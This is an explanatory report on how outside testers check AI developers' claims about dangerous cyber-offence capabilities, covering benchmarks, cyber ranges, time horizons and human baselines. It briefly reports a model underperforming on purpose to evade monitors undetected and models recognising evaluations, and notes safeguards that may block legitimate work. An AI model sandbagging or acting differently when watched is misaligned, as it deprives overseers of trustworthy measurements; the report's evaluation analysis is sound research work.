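# Independent evaluation of AI developers' claims about dangerous capabilities, with cyber offence as the main case

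## Capability claims and who checks them

Companies that build large AI models publish capability claims, which are statements about what those models can do. Some concern dangerous work, such as breaking into computer systems or designing biological weapons. Most readers cannot check these claims because the developer controls the model and usually the tests. Outside organisations, called third-party testers, test the model themselves or examine the developer's evidence. Some of the boldest claims in 2026 have concerned hacking.

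On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported an "explicit decision" not to make the model publicly available. Access went instead to Project Glasswing, a closed group of partners that includes Apple, Google and Microsoft and aims to secure important software. The shorthand "too dangerous to release" combines a comparison with human hackers, which somebody could in principle test, with a decision Anthropic made in light of that comparison.

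On 17 November 2026, OpenAI claimed in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document, that both of its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "meet the Critical threshold for ...". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra precautions. OpenAI sets its own thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework, where Critical is the level above High.

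OpenAI had first applied the label two months earlier, to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for it, either of which is enough. The first is that the model finds zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) and writes working attacks on them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention. The second is that it devises and carries out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI also offers a plainer version, in which the model works "without a person guiding each step". This is less demanding, because a model that a person put back on track twice a day would still meet it but would not meet the formal definition. Anyone checking the claim must therefore first settle which version OpenAI is claiming.

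A claim about what a model can do does not settle whether its developer should release it, and the two companies then made different choices. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after declaring it Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with new safeguards.

### What happens in a test

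A language model on its own only produces text. To test how well it can hack, a tester connects it to a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The tester may then give it a capture-the-flag challenge, a self-contained exercise that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string of text. The task may also take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an attack takes many linked steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

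A run is one complete attempt. Testers usually make several, since a model that succeeds once can fail the next time. Each run has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write and so roughly limits effort. Models often do better with a bigger budget, a better harness or clearer prompts. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model.

A model's name does not fully identify the version being tested. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and versions under one name can differ in ability. Developers also add refusals and filters to the public product, which a tester may ask them to remove. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the UK government's hardest cyber range in all 12 of its runs with its safeguards off. OpenAI's own published results for GPT-6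 Astra likewise come from the version available to approved security users under a programme called Daybreak Blue, which refuses less than the default version.

### Kinds of claim, and the evidence each would need

A benchmark score is the most concrete claim a developer can make. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits (working attacks) for vulnerabilities that are already public. To rely on that figure, an outsider needs to know the tasks, the harness, the budget and the number of runs, and needs some assurance that the model had not seen the answers in training (a problem called contamination). OpenAI was worried enough about contamination to build a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The newer test is better evidence, but outsiders cannot repeat it unless OpenAI shares it. The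 older test also cannot be used to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a stronger model, because Astra already has a perfect score.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the model. It reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities, meaning that it triggered flaws somebody had already found, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 948 is therefore a test result, although such scores can look like discoveries. It is fairly informative because OpenAI used the same harness for both models, so the gain comes mostly from the model.

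Checking Anthropic's sentence about the most skilled humans requires a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the model, with similar tools and a similar amount of time. It also requires a description of those people, because beating students is a different result from beating professionals who break browsers. The phrase "all but the most skilled" also places the model near the top of a ranking of all human hackers, and no complete ranking of that kind exists.

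To make a threshold claim, a developer weighs test scores, expert trials and its own judgement against a written standard. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most direct evidence came from experts who tested the model on a browser and an operating system that were both hardened, meaning that the easy ways to break in had already been closed. Astra found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks on them. In the browser case, opening a single file let the attack run commands on the underlying computer. These are strong demonstrations, but they cover only two targets. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems without giving a number, so OpenAI had to use its own judgement to decide whether the evidence met it.

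A finding that a model has not reached a threshold is much harder to support than a finding that it has. In the November system card, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Sol falls short of the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's contribution to building better AI. One good demonstration can establish that a model has an ability, but even many failures don't quite establish that it lacks one, because the testers may have chosen a poor harness or stopped too early. The model may also have held back, a behaviour known as sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model underperformed on purpose without being detected.

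In August 2026, before it had finished testing, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", a weaker statement that falls between the two verdicts. The statement describes the company's evidence as much as the model, and an outsider could hardly refute it. It is still useful because it gives other people a reason to prepare before there is proof.

The last kind of claim is a count of real flaws found. OpenAI credited GPT-6 Cyber with finding 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* (van Weelie, 2026) put the number for Mythos Preview at "thousands" across major operating systems and browsers, though the real-world importance of those findings was later disputed. The people who maintain the software can independently confirm that a flaw is real, new and serious. According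 to OpenAI, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the 81 as high severity and began shipping fixes. But maintainers cannot tell from a vulnerability report how many false alarms the model raised, how much human help it had, or what a good human team would have found for the same money. Without that information, a count is weak evidence about how the model compares with an expert.

### Why a developer may err in either direction

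When a new model is close to a capability threshold, declaring that it has crossed the threshold can cause delays and disruption for the company. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model, both during development and before release, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also block legitimate work by mistake, including work unrelated to security, which companies are reluctant to tell their customers. Rating Astra High instead of Critical would have avoided much of this delay and disruption.

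An AI company that gains from a fast release also decides whether the release is too risky. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, calls this a structural conflict of interest. The company's safety staff can come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early.

Developers also have an incentive to play up dangerous capabilities, though it is easier to miss. The ability to break into well-defended systems is a hazard in a public product, but it is a selling point to a bank that wants to find its own weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview named eleven partner organisations, including JPMorganChase and Nvidia. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company also published a 244-page model card without making the model commercially available,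 which it had never done before. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, while the model's Critical rating justifies withholding it from everyone else. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is very capable, and press coverage spreads that message for free.

A decent reply to this is that both companies gave something up when they issued their warnings. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, at least for a time, and OpenAI accepted delay and user annoyance. Such sacrifices make the warnings more believable, but how much more is hard to judge from outside, because a short list of privileged customers can itself raise demand.

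Developers can also make mistakes without any motive to mislead. A developer that elicits a model's capabilities badly will understate what it can do, and one that overlooks contamination will overstate it. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have a limited ability to foresee the external risks of their own systems, and argue that cohesive teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts. Mowshowitz's list of highlights from the GPT-6.2 card includes the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

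### Who the testers are

Two of the main testers are government bodies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It builds its own cyber ranges and ran the 12 attempts described above, which it published in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026, the center appeared in reports as CAISSI. Both bodies test some models before release under arrangements with the developers, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed.

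METR, a non-profit, is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit, studies whether models deceive the people who oversee them. In November 2026 both joined a pilot scheme that places outside assessors inside OpenAI. Transluce and Goodfire, which study the inner workings and behaviour of models, joined too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* assigns them alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring, so the scheme does not directly test the claim that Astra is Critical at hacking. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the scheme fell far short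 of what the company had promised.

Commercial firms do this work too, including Irregular, a security company that tests models' offensive skills for their developers. University researchers write many of the public benchmarks, but they mostly work with publicly available models. This limits them because a model with its filters on may refuse the task they want to measure.

### Verification and evaluation

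These bodies do two different jobs, which Brundage and colleagues call verification and evaluation. Verification means "confirming whether a specific claim, commitment, or property" is true. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Their term for both is assessment. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

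AISI's work with its cyber range is evaluation. The institute measured how far GPT-6.2 Astra could get through one network. The result is relevant to OpenAI's condition about end-to-end attacks, but AISI did not set out to judge whether the model had crossed the Preparedness Framework's threshold. Mozilla's engineers do a small piece of verification when they confirm that a reported flaw is real, and they do not need access to the model. A tester could also verify a benchmark score by reading the logs of the developer's runs, without running the benchmark again.

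The value of such a check depends on what the checker had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the researchers acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the researchers work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if audits became routine, but the definitions are sound regardless of that interest.

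A claim must be precise enough to be true or false before anyone can verify it. "Scored 100% on ExploitBench" is precise enough once the developer names the version and settings. For "surpass all but the most skilled humans", someone must first specify which humans, which tasks, and how much time.

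## Turning "as good as an expert" into a measurement

After choosing the humans, the tasks and the time limit, a tester still has to decide whether to measure "as good as an expert" by speed, success rate, cost or quality of work. Each of these choices can change the result.

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares the speed of people and CAI on capture-the-flag challenges. CAI is an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a harness and picks its own next steps. It was 799 times faster than people on the "very easy" challenges but only slightly faster on the harder ones. A developer could use the same data to advertise a model as hundreds of times faster than humans or about as fast, depending on which challenges it cited.

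The choice of people matters as much. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) examined how far AI helps people below expert level. Given eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots, novices and more technical users almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The gap is huge, but we can infer very little from it about experts, because few if any took part.

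Professionals who have used the models disagree about how good they are, partly because they are judging different work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects several verdicts on Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, wrote that frontier models including Mythos Preview did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks. But in curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no advance on earlier tools. None of these was a controlled comparison. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly a large advance at exploiting flaws, but its advantage at finding them is harder to establish because companies also began spending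 much more on looking for them.

Testers have three main ways to get beyond such impressions: difficulty tiers, time horizons and head-to-head trials.

### Difficulty tiers

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag challenges into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It runs a model several times on each challenge and averages the success rate within each tier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tier, where no model could complete a task before April 2025. Each run in the upper two tiers had a budget of up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2.5 million in the lower two, so scores from the upper and lower tiers come from different conditions.

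Tiers are easy to understand, and no human has to sit the test. But "expert" here describes the task, so we can't tell from the 73% what an expert would score. Experts often get expert-level questions wrong. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, people with PhDs in the field get only about 65% right. Mythos Preview beats good security professionals if they would solve 60% of AISI's top tier, but is well behind them if they would solve 95%.

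### Time horizons

METR's method replaces the tiers with a continuous scale, the time a skilled person needs for each task. METR first assembles tasks and finds or estimates their human times. Its set has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task:

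P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the slope. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that near-copies do not dominate the fit.

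Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.8. For a task that takes a person 2.5 hours, t/h is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 0.8 is about 0.33. The chance of success is therefore 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 75%. For a 40-hour task, t/h is 4, and the chance is about 25%.

Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/b), which is only about 1.8 hours for this model. With a slope of 1.6, the 80% horizon would be 4.2 hours, while the 50% horizon would still be 10 hours. A reported horizon therefore means little without its success rate.

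METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, although people often take it to be how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon, rather than being even on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

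The formula assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 models. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

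The 50% threshold is also disputed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, proposes comparing the model's success curve with the curve for METR's human participants, who also fail some tasks. The horizon is then the longest task at which the model is more reliable than the people. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This is closer to what "as good as an expert" means, but it depends on how often the people failed, and a contractor who gives up early counts as a failure just like one who lacks the skill.

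Several groups have applied the method to hacking. Peters (2025) used five existing benchmarks and found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, with a single attempt at each task. The firm Lyptus Research followed in 2026 with a larger study, using 291 tasks and ten security professionals. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered short-term paid work on tasks matched to each expert's skills. Matching probably makes the experts faster, and so gives the model a shorter horizon than a comparison with generalists would.

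According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models in the Lyptus study had a 50% horizon of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Because the same model can produce such different results, any reported horizon should include the token budget.

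AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter success rate of 80% and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. That figure is not comparable with the three hours from Lyptus, because the models, tasks, budgets and success rates all differ. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

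Those two models also brought the method close to its limit. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the small budget, and a curve cannot show where success falls off if the model hardly ever fails. METR likewise warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

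### Measured and estimated human times

A time horizon is only as reliable as the human completion times it is based on. For many of its tasks, METR pays and times professionals who have, on average, about five years of relevant experience. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the model. Like a new hire, they start each task without prior context, so someone who already knew the system would probably be faster.

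METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the result is 4 hours, whereas an ordinary average would be 5. The calculation excludes failed attempts, so a task that most people fail can still have a short human time if the few who solve it are quick.

Many tasks have no measured human time, so a researcher or outside expert estimates one. This is most common for long tasks, which are expensive to pay people to do and matter most for evaluating the strongest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) discloses that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and has only a few human baselines for its six longest.

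The 20-hour figure for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, is also an estimate. A headline that a model did "20 hours of expert work" in that simulation would rest on AISI's judgement of how long people would need.

Such judgements can be very inaccurate. METR (2026) compared estimates with measured times for the same tasks and calculated that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. If AISI's estimate is off by up to that factor, the true figure for The Last Ones could be anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. Timing one person is only a little more accurate, since 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length.

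These errors don't simply cancel out, because the longest tasks on a list of uncertain times are likely to be ones whose times were overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction by METR lowered those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% cut.

The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the revised tasks and to chance variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software.

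### Head-to-head trials

The most direct method is to give professionals and models the same job. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals, several existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built, on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices). In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and a separate module checks their findings before submission.

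Each professional received a flat $2,000 and the same kind of virtual machine as the agents, and was asked to spend at least ten hours on the work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. A researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them.

Each valid flaw earned points for difficulty and severity. The difficulty points reflected how hard the flaw was to find and exploit, with a penalty for contestants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. The severity points ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. For example, a critical flaw rated 3 for finding and 3 for exploiting earned 14 points if the contestant exploited it, and 10.4 if they only confirmed it.

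| Contestant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (a simpler harness), GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with a mix of models therefore came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. If the researchers had ranked contestants by the share of their reports that were valid, it would have beaten only one professional. A client who has to investigate every report might well prefer that ranking.

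Scores depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5 outscored five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex, and none in CyAgent. Each score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and the second-placed entry used several models. The trial's models date from 2025, which is old for this field, and stronger ones would probably score higher.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Their comparison uses the GPT-5 version, which cost $18 an hour but came seventh.

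The agent and the professionals also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which handled graphical interfaces badly, missed it. ARTEMIS broke into an older server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers refused to load its page. The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was spotting the flaws.

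The ranking is fragile because the sample is small. ARTEMIS beat the second-best professional by only 5.2 points. That professional had noticed a directory server but never went back to it. Some participants earned 10 points for reporting the same server as vulnerable, which would have been enough to put the professional ahead. If the trial had recruited only five of these ten people, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS could have finished first or last, depending on which five. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests.

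Pay can also bias the result. Low fees put off people who can earn more elsewhere, and a flat fee gives participants no financial reason to keep looking after their first few findings. Both would lower the human scores and make the model look better by comparison. This study paid participants $200 an hour for ten hours, whatever they found. That is not bad pay, but companies that buy reports of flaws usually pay far more for serious ones.

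For these reasons, published guidance asks testers to describe the people they compare a model with as carefully as the model itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, how they performed, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and how it chose another reference point, such as expert judgement. These requirements would apply equally well to hacking tests.

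Lin and colleagues report most of these details. Several participants had discovered critical flaws in widely used software, but none rated their overall hacking skill above 8 on a scale where 10 means "global expert". The study therefore compares ARTEMIS with competent working professionals and can't settle Anthropic's claim that models surpass "all but the most skilled humans". The winner also got a head start by studying the public part of the network before the official start.

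Competitions offer much larger samples. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* draws on a November 2025 contest in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human teams faced 36 challenges. But teams were counted even if they made only one attempt, so casual entrants may have lowered the human results. Hack The Box also ran the contest and, as a vendor, has a commercial interest in the subject.

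### Whether the test supports the claim

A well-run trial can still be poor evidence for the claim a developer bases on it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls this a problem of validity, which is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score. It advises readers to establish what the claim is, what the test measured, and whether the two match.

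In the ARTEMIS trial, one combination of harness and models outscored nine of ten professionals in ten hours on one university network, under one scoring rule. That result is narrower than the claim that "the model matches an expert penetration tester". The guide describes five types of validity, which help to show what is missing between the result and the broader claim.

Content validity means that the test covers all the relevant parts of the job. The trial included searching a large network, exploiting flaws and writing them up. It excluded tricking staff into giving away access, and it lasted ten hours, whereas a normal engagement takes one or two weeks. Capture-the-flag challenges cover much less of the job than the trial did.

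Criterion validity is the extent to which a test's results agree with an established standard. There is no accepted measure of penetration testers' skill, but performance on a live network is a reasonable stand-in, and capture-the-flag scores track it poorly. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent.

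A test has construct validity if it measures the skill it is meant to measure, here expertise in penetration testing. Time horizons may lack it because they treat the time a task takes humans as a measure of its difficulty. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard. A model could therefore reach a long time horizon with a mix of strengths unlike any human expert's.

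External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings. The university's IT staff knew about the trial and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the result may not hold against an organisation that is actively defending itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides some evidence that it would carry over for the newest models, which broke into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Test results seem to carry over less well outside hacking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

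Consequential validity concerns what people do with the result. A company that believes a model matches an expert penetration tester may stop paying for human testers, and the title of Hack The Box's report encourages employers to think this way. If the university had relied on ARTEMIS alone, it would have had false alarms to sort through, and the Windows machine that eight of the ten professionals broke into would have stayed open to attackers.

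## Hacking challenges and simulated networks

The ARTEMIS trial used a real university network, which makes it hard to repeat. Most tests of hacking ability use artificial targets, from single puzzles to whole simulated companies. The larger targets come closer to a real attack, but they take months to build and one run can last many hours. Testers therefore tend to use several kinds of target, and a reader needs to know which kind a claim is based on.

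### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets a target, such as a small website or a single program, along with some standard tools and an instruction to find the flag. It can normally reach the flag only by exploiting a weakness that the challenge's author put in the target. The format comes from human competitions, whose usual subjects include cryptography, website flaws and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

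Software can score large numbers of runs cheaply and without a judge, because it only has to check whether the model submitted the right string. Mythos Preview's 73% on AISI's expert tier is an average over five runs at each challenge. It could come from a model that always solves about three quarters of the challenges and never solves the rest, or from one that has roughly a three-in-four chance at every challenge. An attacker who can keep trying would much prefer the second model, because it would solve nearly all the challenges if given five tries at each.

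Pass-or-fail scoring also gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that completes every step except the last scores zero, the same as one that never finds a starting point.

The bigger omission is that these challenges don't test a whole attack. As AISI points out, even expert-level challenges test particular skills in isolation, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines and can take people days or weeks. Challenges are also guaranteed to contain a weakness, whereas real attackers don't know whether one exists, and a good part of their skill lies in deciding where to look and when to give up.

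Close scores on these challenges don't support a ranking. In the spring of 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its expert tier. The news site gentic.news reported a score of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. But AISI's own April figure for Mythos Preview was 73%. The 4.4-point difference between the two figures for Mythos Preview is larger than the 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the gentic.news report. AISI may have changed the set of challenges or added runs in between.

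### Exploit-writing benchmarks

Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are separate tasks, and some benchmarks test only the second. The best known is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit "given a vulnerability", according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. All the flaws are in Chrome's V8 engine. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code.

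Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of it in July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model and a few days before the company was due to release the full weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give the main results in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%. However, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models, which only their developers can run, achieved it on an average of 20.

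Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing a single full attack, so the benchmark evidently gives credit for partial progress. That makes the score more informative than a plain pass or fail, but also easier to misread. The lack of any full attack is the more relevant result for judging whether Kimi K3 could take over a browser today. The 32% is more useful for guessing what its successor will do, since a model that already gets part of the way may not need much improvement to finish.

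GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, far above Kimi K3, but the two scores may not come from the same test. MindFort, a security vendor, describes the set behind Astra's score as 20 flaws across 13 releases of Chrome, with arbitrary code execution required on each. AISI and CAISI used 41 flaws. OpenAI's newer test also has 20 flaws, so MindFort may have confused the two. Either way, the comparison isn't reliable until someone confirms that the tasks and the scoring were the same.

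Astra's score fell sharply on the newer test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's results, reports 39.0% on flaws from the previous three months and 42.4% on ExploitGym, another benchmark of the same type.

The drop from 100% to 39% has at least two possible explanations. Astra may have seen write-ups of the older flaws in training, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Running an older model on both sets would help to separate these explanations. If its training data ended before any of the flaws became public, it can't have seen the answers, so any drop in its score would have to come from the newer flaws being harder to exploit.

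These benchmarks don't test the search for the flaw, which is often the slowest part of the work. ExploitBench also covers only one piece of software, the JavaScript engine V8. V8 is a demanding target that professionals take seriously, but a model that is very good at attacking JavaScript engines may be much worse at attacking an email server.

### Cyber ranges

On a cyber range, the model starts on one machine in a simulated network and has to reach a goal deeper inside it. The model must plan a route, follow it and recover when something fails.

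The attack in AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI records how many runs reach the end and how many steps the model completes. It also plots steps completed against tokens used.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The three full runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run, and the model was still making progress as it neared that limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised both the number of full runs and the average.

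A month later, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished twice as many runs as the first, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That article reports that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 runs, while gentic.news reports 2 of 10. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also used a 32-step company network.

| Model | Runs finished | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
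| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading American closed models, July 2026 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's single success shows that a model anyone can download is able to take over a weakly defended network from start to finish. That run was not typical, since by the same arithmetic as before, its nine other runs averaged about 15 steps, roughly where Opus 4.6 usually stopped.

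AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The table therefore does not compare Kimi K3 with the versions of the American models that the public can use. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Counting completed steps doesn't measure a model's ability on steps it never reaches. This affected results on Cooling Tower, AISI's other range of this period, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed the range. AISI explains that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, before reaching the machinery, so the result doesn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment. The May checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs,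 and was the first model to do so.

The same thing can happen on any range where the steps come in a fixed order, because one hard step early on can hide a model's ability at later steps. Testers can avoid this by starting some runs partway through, but those runs don't test the whole attack.

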